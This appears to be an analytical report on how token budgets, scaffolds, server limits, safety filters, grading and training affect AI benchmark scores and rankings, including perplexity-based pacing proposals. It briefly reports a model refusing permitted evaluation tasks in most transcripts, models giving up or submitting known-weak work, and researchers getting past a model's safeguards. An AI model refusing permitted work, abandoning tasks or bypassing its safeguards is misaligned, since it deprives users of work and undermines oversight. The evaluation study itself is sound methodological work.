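| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, not told if right | Gain from resubmitting, told if right | Solved in one long run | Solved in any of ten short runs |
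|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Resubmitting raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points when averaged across the two conditions. Scores reached 90% of the gain within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but took twelve or thirteen on Humanity's Last Exam.

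Splitting the budget made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a model answers questions without using tools. On HealthBench, ten runs sharing the budget beat a single run once the total reached about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro the total had to reach 23 million. A model repairing software has to learn how the code is organized before it can fix anything, and a tenth of a small budget may run out before then.

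HealthBench scores now seem to depend heavily on computing, although the curve for a single run was flat. Part of this apparent effect may come from the marking. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the replies, and for this table the researchers set a pass mark of 0.38 out of 1. They checked the grader against two stronger models. Where those two agreed, its mark was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of replies and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such balanced errors cancel out. They do in an average, but a task counts as solved if *any* reply passes, so a mark that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low does no harm if another reply passes. The same problem applies to the gain from resubmitting. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

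### Help a user may not have

If a model is told during a test whether its answers are right, its score could exaggerate how well it would do in ordinary use. Someone who asks a model a hard question usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not be able to give that feedback.

On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from a larger budget was nearly the same whether or not the model was told if its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain fell from 15.5 points with feedback to 8.3 without it. The questions there have short answers, so a model that is repeatedly told it is wrong can rule out many candidates. The effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically clear only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

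The comparison doesn't settle the whole objection, because even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. A user who receives six different answers still has to choose one. The researchers therefore scored these runs again by the first answer alone and by the last answer alone, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working repair kept it. The broader findings about long runs and repeated runs held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

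The objection is therefore strong for medical advice and exam questions, where the examiner is partly responsible for the published gains. It is much weaker for programming, because both the programmer and the model can run the code to see whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that feedback on correctness is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof.

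### Why long tasks run out first

A fixed budget doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve them, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking puzzles. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*β*, with *β* between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the length of a task therefore raises the tokens needed by 60 to 100%. Wasted steps can't fully explain the increase, because the comparison used the successful run that needed the fewest tokens. Longer tasks take more steps, and each step uses tokens. But individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

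If a tester lowers the token budget, the longest tasks become impossible first, while models can still make a full attempt at short ones. AISI estimates that one very long task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on it, even for models that could complete it with a larger budget.

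The time horizon is especially sensitive to this because it depends on those long tasks. AISI calculated horizons for its hacking puzzles at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

With twenty times the token budget, the models' horizon grew about sevenfold. If tokens had been the only limit, the power law implies that it would have grown at least twentyfold. Other problems also held the models back on long tasks, presumably including early mistakes they never recovered from.

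The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that the horizon on these puzzles had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the year before its July 2026 summary, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, using the same models and puzzles. For scale, a trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

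The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one, because a horizon can only be estimated if models fail some of the tasks. METR's note quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. The cap hides some of a model's ability, but it also keeps the test hard enough to distinguish between models.

Large token budgets can be inexpensive. In the earlier hacking study, which AISI carried out with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 puzzles would cost about $3,600 per model. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the hacking study only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

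Irregular proposed cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as a way to find a sensible stopping point. It starts high, because small budgets buy few successes, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest gives good value, although a few late successes may lie beyond it. (Which budget a safety test should use is a separate question, taken up later.)

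In that study, AISI was unsure whether its findings would apply to software, because METR's results suggested they might not hold for all software tasks. The later experiments support this doubt, since Terminal-Bench scores kept rising while SWE-Bench Pro scores barely moved.

### Why newer models gain more

Earlier models gained little from extra tokens. According to AISI, they tended to lose track of where they were, recover badly from failures and plan poorly over long stretches, so with a larger token budget they mostly kept failing for longer. From November 2025, AISI and Irregular found models that could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks.

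McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in the analysis (the five in the main experiment and the hacking puzzles). From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking puzzles, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure comes from the same 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

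Efficiency improved less consistently. On the hacking puzzles, the newest model needed about a quarter of the oldest model's tokens, or about two-fifths counting only puzzles that every model could solve. On Terminal-Bench, it needed about two-thirds as many tokens as the oldest model. Efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

If newer models were only more efficient, their curves would have the same shape as the old ones, shifted to the left, and an old model could catch up with a large enough computing budget. If newer models have greater reach, an old model's score levels off while a new one's keeps rising. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. When this happens, a test with a small budget understates a new model's capability more than an old one's.

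This applies to long single runs. When the budget was split among independent runs, newer models gained less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, probably because their first answer was more often right. With only six models, these are just tendencies. They are also averages, and AISI reports that on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

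### When the tasks run out

More computing can reveal more ability only if the test contains tasks hard enough to need it, and by early 2026 METR was running short of such tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs each task six times, up to a token and time limit, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This guards against setting the token limit too low, but it can't make up for a lack of long tasks.

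*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the test that the few remaining failures gave little evidence of where its limit lay. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The human task times used to calculate these horizons are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a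 systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The token budget had a larger effect in AISI's hacking tests, where it changed the horizon by a factor of seven and also changed the trend.

METR responded to the shortage with a new set of tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving rapidly on tasks where a computer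 can check the result, but were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Capability curves are hard to draw for tasks such as writing a research proposal, because a researcher would have to read a new proposal for each budget and each run. A computer can mark a program after every submission at almost no cost, so testers will have far more curves for work that a computer can check. AISI thinks extra computing also helps most with this kind of work, since the model can test its own attempts as it goes. The steep curves from hacking and mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how much a larger budget would improve a research proposal, and so far hardly anyone has measured that directly.

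## How much depends on the software and rules around the model?

Claude Fable 5 has at least three published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 83.1% on the official list, 84.3% from Anthropic, and 80.52% on Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) page. The official run used Claude Code, while Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent, a plainer scaffold. Vals AI set the model to maximum effort and Anthropic set it to high, so their runs also differed in the amount of computing used.

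Part of such a spread is luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. With one run per task, a score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from word choice. Averaging five independent runs would reduce a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.7 (1.5/√5). A change in the set-up has to move a score by clearly more than this random variation before anyone can be confident it had an effect.

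### The request and its route to the model

GPQA Diamond is a simple test, with 198 science questions and four options for each, but Epoch AI found that four popular testing programs all word the request differently. Only some ask the model to think step by step, and the default temperature ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different wordings and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with a single wording. So on short questions, wording seems to matter little for current reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Epoch AI reports that wording mattered more for earlier models and still can when a model has to act over many steps.

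The interface testers use to reach a model can matter more. It is usually an API, an interface for programs, and many testers use a common format that OpenAI introduced and most other companies accept. That format doesn't always support every feature of a model. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a score 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, when testers used MiniMax's own interface. This figure is extreme, and it comes from a company reporting on its own product. OpenAI's equivalent figure, for SWE-bench Verified, is at most 3%.

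Anyone can host a model with published weights, and Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores depended on the host for every such model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed less output than they advertised. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also choose the engine, the program that does the model's arithmetic. Pape and colleagues ran one set of weights on five engines with the same prompts and hardware (cited in Verma, 2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*). Accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by up to 16.6 points, partly because of default settings that a tester could have corrected.

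### The scaffold

Companies tune their coding scaffolds for their own models, so many people expect METR's general-purpose scaffolds to understate what those models can do. METR checked this in February 2026. It had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action goes ahead.

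METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR's researcher read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs and checked all the runs for cheating.

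METR compared the scaffolds using the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly redraws the results at random and recalculates the horizons. Two equally good scaffolds would each come out ahead about half the time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe.

Opus 4.5 was still improving near the end of its token budget in Claude Code, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result was nearly the same.

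Judging by the transcripts, the commercial scaffolds may have had no advantage because people mostly use them interactively, checking the work as it goes along, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a limited number of queries, it several times used most of them on a script that never printed the results.

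This is good evidence against a huge advantage, but a moderate one could have gone undetected because time horizon estimates have wide margins of error. METR's researcher thought that prompts telling the model not to give up early might help somewhat. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also do better in that scaffold, though probably not by more than a factor of two. The comparison was also demanding for the commercial scaffolds, because METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe.

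On SWE-bench Verified the scaffold mattered much more. Epoch AI found that changing it moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Both studies included GPT-5, so a difference in models can't explain why their results disagree. The tasks differ, but the choice of scaffolds probably matters too. METR compared pairs of good scaffolds, while Epoch AI's 11% is the widest gap it found. A very good scaffold may gain little over a sound one, even though a poor one can lose a lot of points.

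On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored about five points less in the Terminus 2 scaffold than in Codex CLI. Much of that gap may come from the way Terminus 2 waits for commands to finish, rather than from Codex's quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that this waiting made Terminus 2 run out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent at one high effort setting. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the leaderboard's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did, close to its 83.4% in Codex CLI.

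Differences are also small on Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard, which uses faults in the company's business software. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.9% in Claude Code and 65.9% in GitHub Copilot, while Opus 4.6 scored 65.7% and 66.9%. The margins of error overlap for both models. For each model, the higher-scoring run took roughly eight minutes per task and the other took roughly four.

Tools have an effect of their own. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them.

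### Limits on the server

In a test like Terminal-Bench, the model installs software and runs programs, so the machine it works on is part of the test. The operator guarantees each container a certain amount of memory and processing power, and sets a maximum above which the system shuts the container down. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended a single amount for each task. Anthropic at first used that amount as both the guarantee and the maximum, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of server errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also didn't match the official list, which came from servers that allow brief overuse.

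In an experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model at six levels of resources, with the same scaffold and tasks each time. Server errors affected 5.8% of runs under the strictest resource limit and 0.5% with no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one.

Fewer crashes accounted for less than half of the 6-point gain. Tripling the limit cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points. Without the limit, the model could use previously impossible methods, such as installing very large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

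One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first works only if the memory limit is high enough.

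The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Over 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead below 3 points on such tests until they know the set-ups matched. Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the scores. The remaining errors are mostly replies that exceed the output limit and refusals by the model.

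### When a filter passes the task to another model

The filter that distinguishes Fable 5 from Mythos 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers on subjects such as hacking and dangerous biology. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request went to Opus 4.8 and the user got a notice. The API refused blocked requests by default, but developers could turn on the same fallback. The same blocked task could therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the test used the fallback.

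In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

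Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before and after the change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from the half of the test that requires finding faults using the records that running software produces, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. In the other half, on integrating software, the score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. The model's score on a separate benchmark of professional work, such as consulting, hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.3%.

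A weaker model would probably have done worse on all types of task. The new filter, which Mercor blames, is a much better explanation for a loss concentrated in debugging. Fable 5's as-deployed capability had fallen, and a company that bought it for debugging would have noticed. But Anthropic had announced new safeguards but no new weights, and there is no reason to think the weights had become worse at finding faults. The July score was at least 10 points below the limit of what the weights could do, since they had scored that much higher in June.

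Mythos 5 allows a more direct comparison. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the filter interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 by itself 82.7%. If the interrupted trials had been typical ones, the mixture should have scored about

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The real score was 2.6 points lower. The filter may have interrupted tasks that Opus 4.8 finds unusually hard, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over half-finished work. Luck could also account for much of the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, the two products scored almost the same, at 80.3% and 80%. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the filter blocks the task.

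The rule for counting blocked tasks can matter more than the filter's effect on the work. Vals AI tested the later Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page gives the scores under two rules.

| Benchmark | Fallback answers count | Tasks with fallback help count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index (a composite) | 67.87% | 66.85% |
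| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, another model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two percentages correspond to 60 successes in all and 28 without help, so Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%. The same run therefore gives three defensible scores. A customer should expect about 23% with the fallback turned on and about 11% without it. The 42% comes closest to measuring the weights, but it covers only tasks that the filter let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

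For the original Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an even larger gap on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% when fallback answers were counted and 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures. The lower figure mostly measures how often science questions triggered the filter, rather than how much science the model knows.

These rates depend heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reports them in under 5% of sessions in ordinary use. Testers also can't always predict the blocks from the wording of a task. On most of the biology benchmarks LatchBio ran, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands, and many came after it had opened a data file.

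Testers can count blocked requests when the block is visible. But one of Fable 5's original safeguards, meant to stop the model from helping rivals build advanced language models, changed the model's capabilities while it ran instead of blocking the request. A tester could therefore have recorded a poor answer with no sign that a safeguard had caused it. Anthropic later apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible, Fortune (2026) reported.

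According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company tests Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to measure what users get. This division is sensible, but a Mythos score still comes from one scaffold and one budget. Removing an outside filter also does not remove any reluctance the model learned in training.

### Finding the answer in the reply

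A program often has to pick the answer out of a model's reply before marking it. Verma tested the effect of this step with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. He generated the replies once and marked the same text in three ways. The model scored 90.37% when the program took the last number in each reply, 87.87% when it took the number after a special marker, and 54.59% when it used a looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs. The looser rule presumably gave a lower score because equals signs also occur in the working.

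The model's text was identical each time, so the marking caused the entire difference of almost 36 points. In a related test, a limit of eight tokens per reply reduced the score to 0.08% because it cut every reply short. Somebody who reads the replies can easily find faults like these, which are almost impossible to detect from the score alone.

### What 6,390 transcripts contained

The UK AI Security Institute ran a systematic check of this kind on its own hacking puzzles. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each made ten attempts at each of 71 puzzles, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models worked in a ReAct scaffold with five tools, including one for submitting answers. Researchers read a sample of failed attempts, then used programs to measure how common the problems they found were. They gave the models code names in which A and B stand for the two developers.

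Model B4 refused outright in at least 30% of its attempts. In about 30% of its transcripts, which were around 800 messages long, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent the refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it used some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The results sheet listed the attempts it refused as ordinary failures. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never tried.

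Other models gave up without using any more tools. After making an attempt, A1, B2 and B3 would declare the puzzle impossible, ask the user for help or sum up their progress. The scaffold replied to every such message with a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and filled the model's limited memory with clutter. Fewer than 75% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 included a tool call, whereas the figure would have been close to 100% for a model that followed the scaffold's instructions.

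Some of the faults came from settings the testers thought they had controlled. They had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but the two from developer A did very little reasoning. B5, the newest model from developer B, solved 55% of the puzzles at least once, although 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. The 55% is therefore a lower bound on what B5 can solve, and the true figure may be much higher.

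These models are old now, and the newest of them, A4 and B5, showed almost no giving-up behaviour in the ten unsolved puzzles that the researchers scanned most closely. Refusals still occur, for example with Fable 5. The institute used another language model to label many of the messages and did not check the labels, so the rates are approximate. The institute's data also don't show which faults a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed, or how many more puzzles B4 could have solved.

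## Does the order of models change when the set-up changes?

Suppose model A always solves the same 60% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The table shows their scores when the tester allows several attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
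| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |

B's scores come from the pass@k formula, 1 − 0.7^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. B takes the lead at the third attempt, although neither model has changed. A is the better choice for someone who will use the first answer they get, and B is better for someone who can easily check each answer and ask again.

B can overtake A only because it has some chance of solving the 40% of tasks where A has none. If A's chance were at least as high as B's on every task, B could never overtake it, because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* never falls as *p* rises. As the number of attempts grows, each model's score approaches the share of tasks it has any chance of solving.

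A similar rule covers every other change of set-up. Say that A leads B by *g* points, and that a new set-up adds *d*_A points to A's score and *d*_B points to B's. The order reverses only if

*d*_B − *d*_A > *g*

Whether a change in set-up reorders the models depends on how unevenly it affects their scores, and its average effect is a poor guide to that. For example, a larger token budget that adds 12 points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but a new scaffold that adds one point to the leader's score and four to the runner-up's reverses any lead of less than three points.

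In some of the results already described, two models swap places when the set-up changes. On Microsoft's bug-fixing leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.2 points in Claude Code but trails it by 1.0 point in GitHub Copilot. GPT-5.5 is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 list, but about a point behind it in Anthropic's run, where both models used mini-SWE-agent. All of these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Measuring how often the order really changes requires comparing many models at once.

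### The same training before every test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared the rankings of 61 models across 24 benchmarks. The order of models often differs between benchmarks, even when the benchmarks are meant to test the same skill. The researchers suspected that this was largely because developers train their models on different material. Some of that material closely resembles a particular benchmark, so a weaker model may rank higher on that benchmark because it was trained on more material like it.

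Zhang and colleagues tested every model twice on each benchmark, first as released and then after giving every model the same extra training on practice questions from that benchmark. These practice questions were separate from the test questions. Each model went through them five times at each of three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model. The researchers kept the version that did best on a third set of questions. This produced 1,464 retrained models, one for each pairing of a model with a benchmark.

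They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau (*τ*), which looks at every possible pair of models:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so *τ* is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The average *τ* between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after the extra training. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs of models. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 440 of these pairs in opposite orders on average before the extra training, and about 220 after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among the mathematics benchmarks, *τ* rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

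Some models' ranks changed a lot. On one question-answering test, Qwen1.5-14B at first ranked 50th, one place below a version of GPT-2 about a fortieth of its size. After the extra training, it ranked 14th.

These figures compare one benchmark with another, but they also show that the training changed the order of models within benchmarks. If two benchmarks had kept their rankings, the *τ* between them would have stayed the same, so three such benchmarks would have made three pairs with an unchanged *τ*. Since *τ* did not rise for only two pairs, the training must have reordered the models on at least 22 of the 24 benchmarks.

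Zhang and colleagues then put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and used principal component analysis to find the single number per model that best reproduces the differences in the table. This number accounted for 70% of the variance for the models as released. After the extra training, it accounted for 86%, and for 93% within the Qwen family alone. The number also tended to be higher for models whose developers had used more computing power to train them. These results give some support to describing a model's capability with a single number, as Ho and colleagues do, at least once every model has had the same preparation.

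However, the result comes from fairly small models, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). When some models are 200 times the size of others, the big ones will beat the small ones at nearly everything, and one number will explain most of the differences. The result doesn't show that one number could also rank the leading commercial models, which are much closer in ability. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice, and none required a model to work through a long task with tools.

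Extending the experiment to the leading models would be difficult because some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to train their models further, and many benchmarks no longer come with practice questions. Extra training may also teach a model new skills, not just uncover old ones. The ranking after training is still more useful to a company choosing a model to adapt to its own work, while the ordinary ranking is more useful to one that will use the model as released.

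### Predicting text as a yardstick

A much older measure of language models needs no questions at all. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage the model gives a probability to every word piece that might come next, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to the piece that did. Then

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next piece)

perplexity = *e*^loss

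If a model gives one piece a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely pieces. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

Perplexity avoids many of the problems with set-ups, because it involves no scaffold, no answer format and no chance to refuse. Zhang and colleagues measured it on encyclopaedia articles, posts from question-and-answer sites and scientific preprints, all from 2025. Every model in the study was older than these texts, so none could have seen them in training. Rankings by perplexity on different kinds of text agreed well, with an average *τ* of 0.76 even for the models as released.

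The perplexity rankings agreed much less well with the benchmarks. The average *τ* between a perplexity ranking and a benchmark ranking was 0.48 for models as released, but 0.74 when every model had extra training first. For base models, which have learned only to continue text, perplexity before the extra training predicted the benchmark order after it, with a *τ* of 0.78. This is good evidence that the new order reflects something the models already had, not just the training. For models that had learned to follow instructions, that *τ* was only 0.51.

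In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use the same measure, perplexity, to compare their most advanced models and should base shared safety standards on it. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. About a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

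*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes measurements that Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on code from its internal collection that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

These figures come from the model at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in December and objected that the measure leaves out this second stage.

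According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a combined capability scale that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it ranks higher by perplexity, but o3 ranks higher on the capability scale, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Ho and colleagues' published estimates put the four models in the same order as Anthropic's scale, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51.

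Kaplan's figures are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Perplexity predicted the order well for base models that then received identical training, but the o-series models had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if it had received the same further training, though experiments on much smaller models are weak evidence for that. Perplexity seems a good guide to the potential of the base models developers start with, but it predicts the order of released products poorly because their later training differs.

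Kaplan raises two other objections to using loss as a limit. A loss limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous, and companies could easily game it by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

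Loss also depends on the text used and on how each model divides text into pieces, so OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's can't go into one ranking. Pachocki lists this difficulty among the weaknesses of his proposal. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts, and they support the proposal despite its faults. Kaplan also considers loss a far better measure of capability than the total computing used in training.

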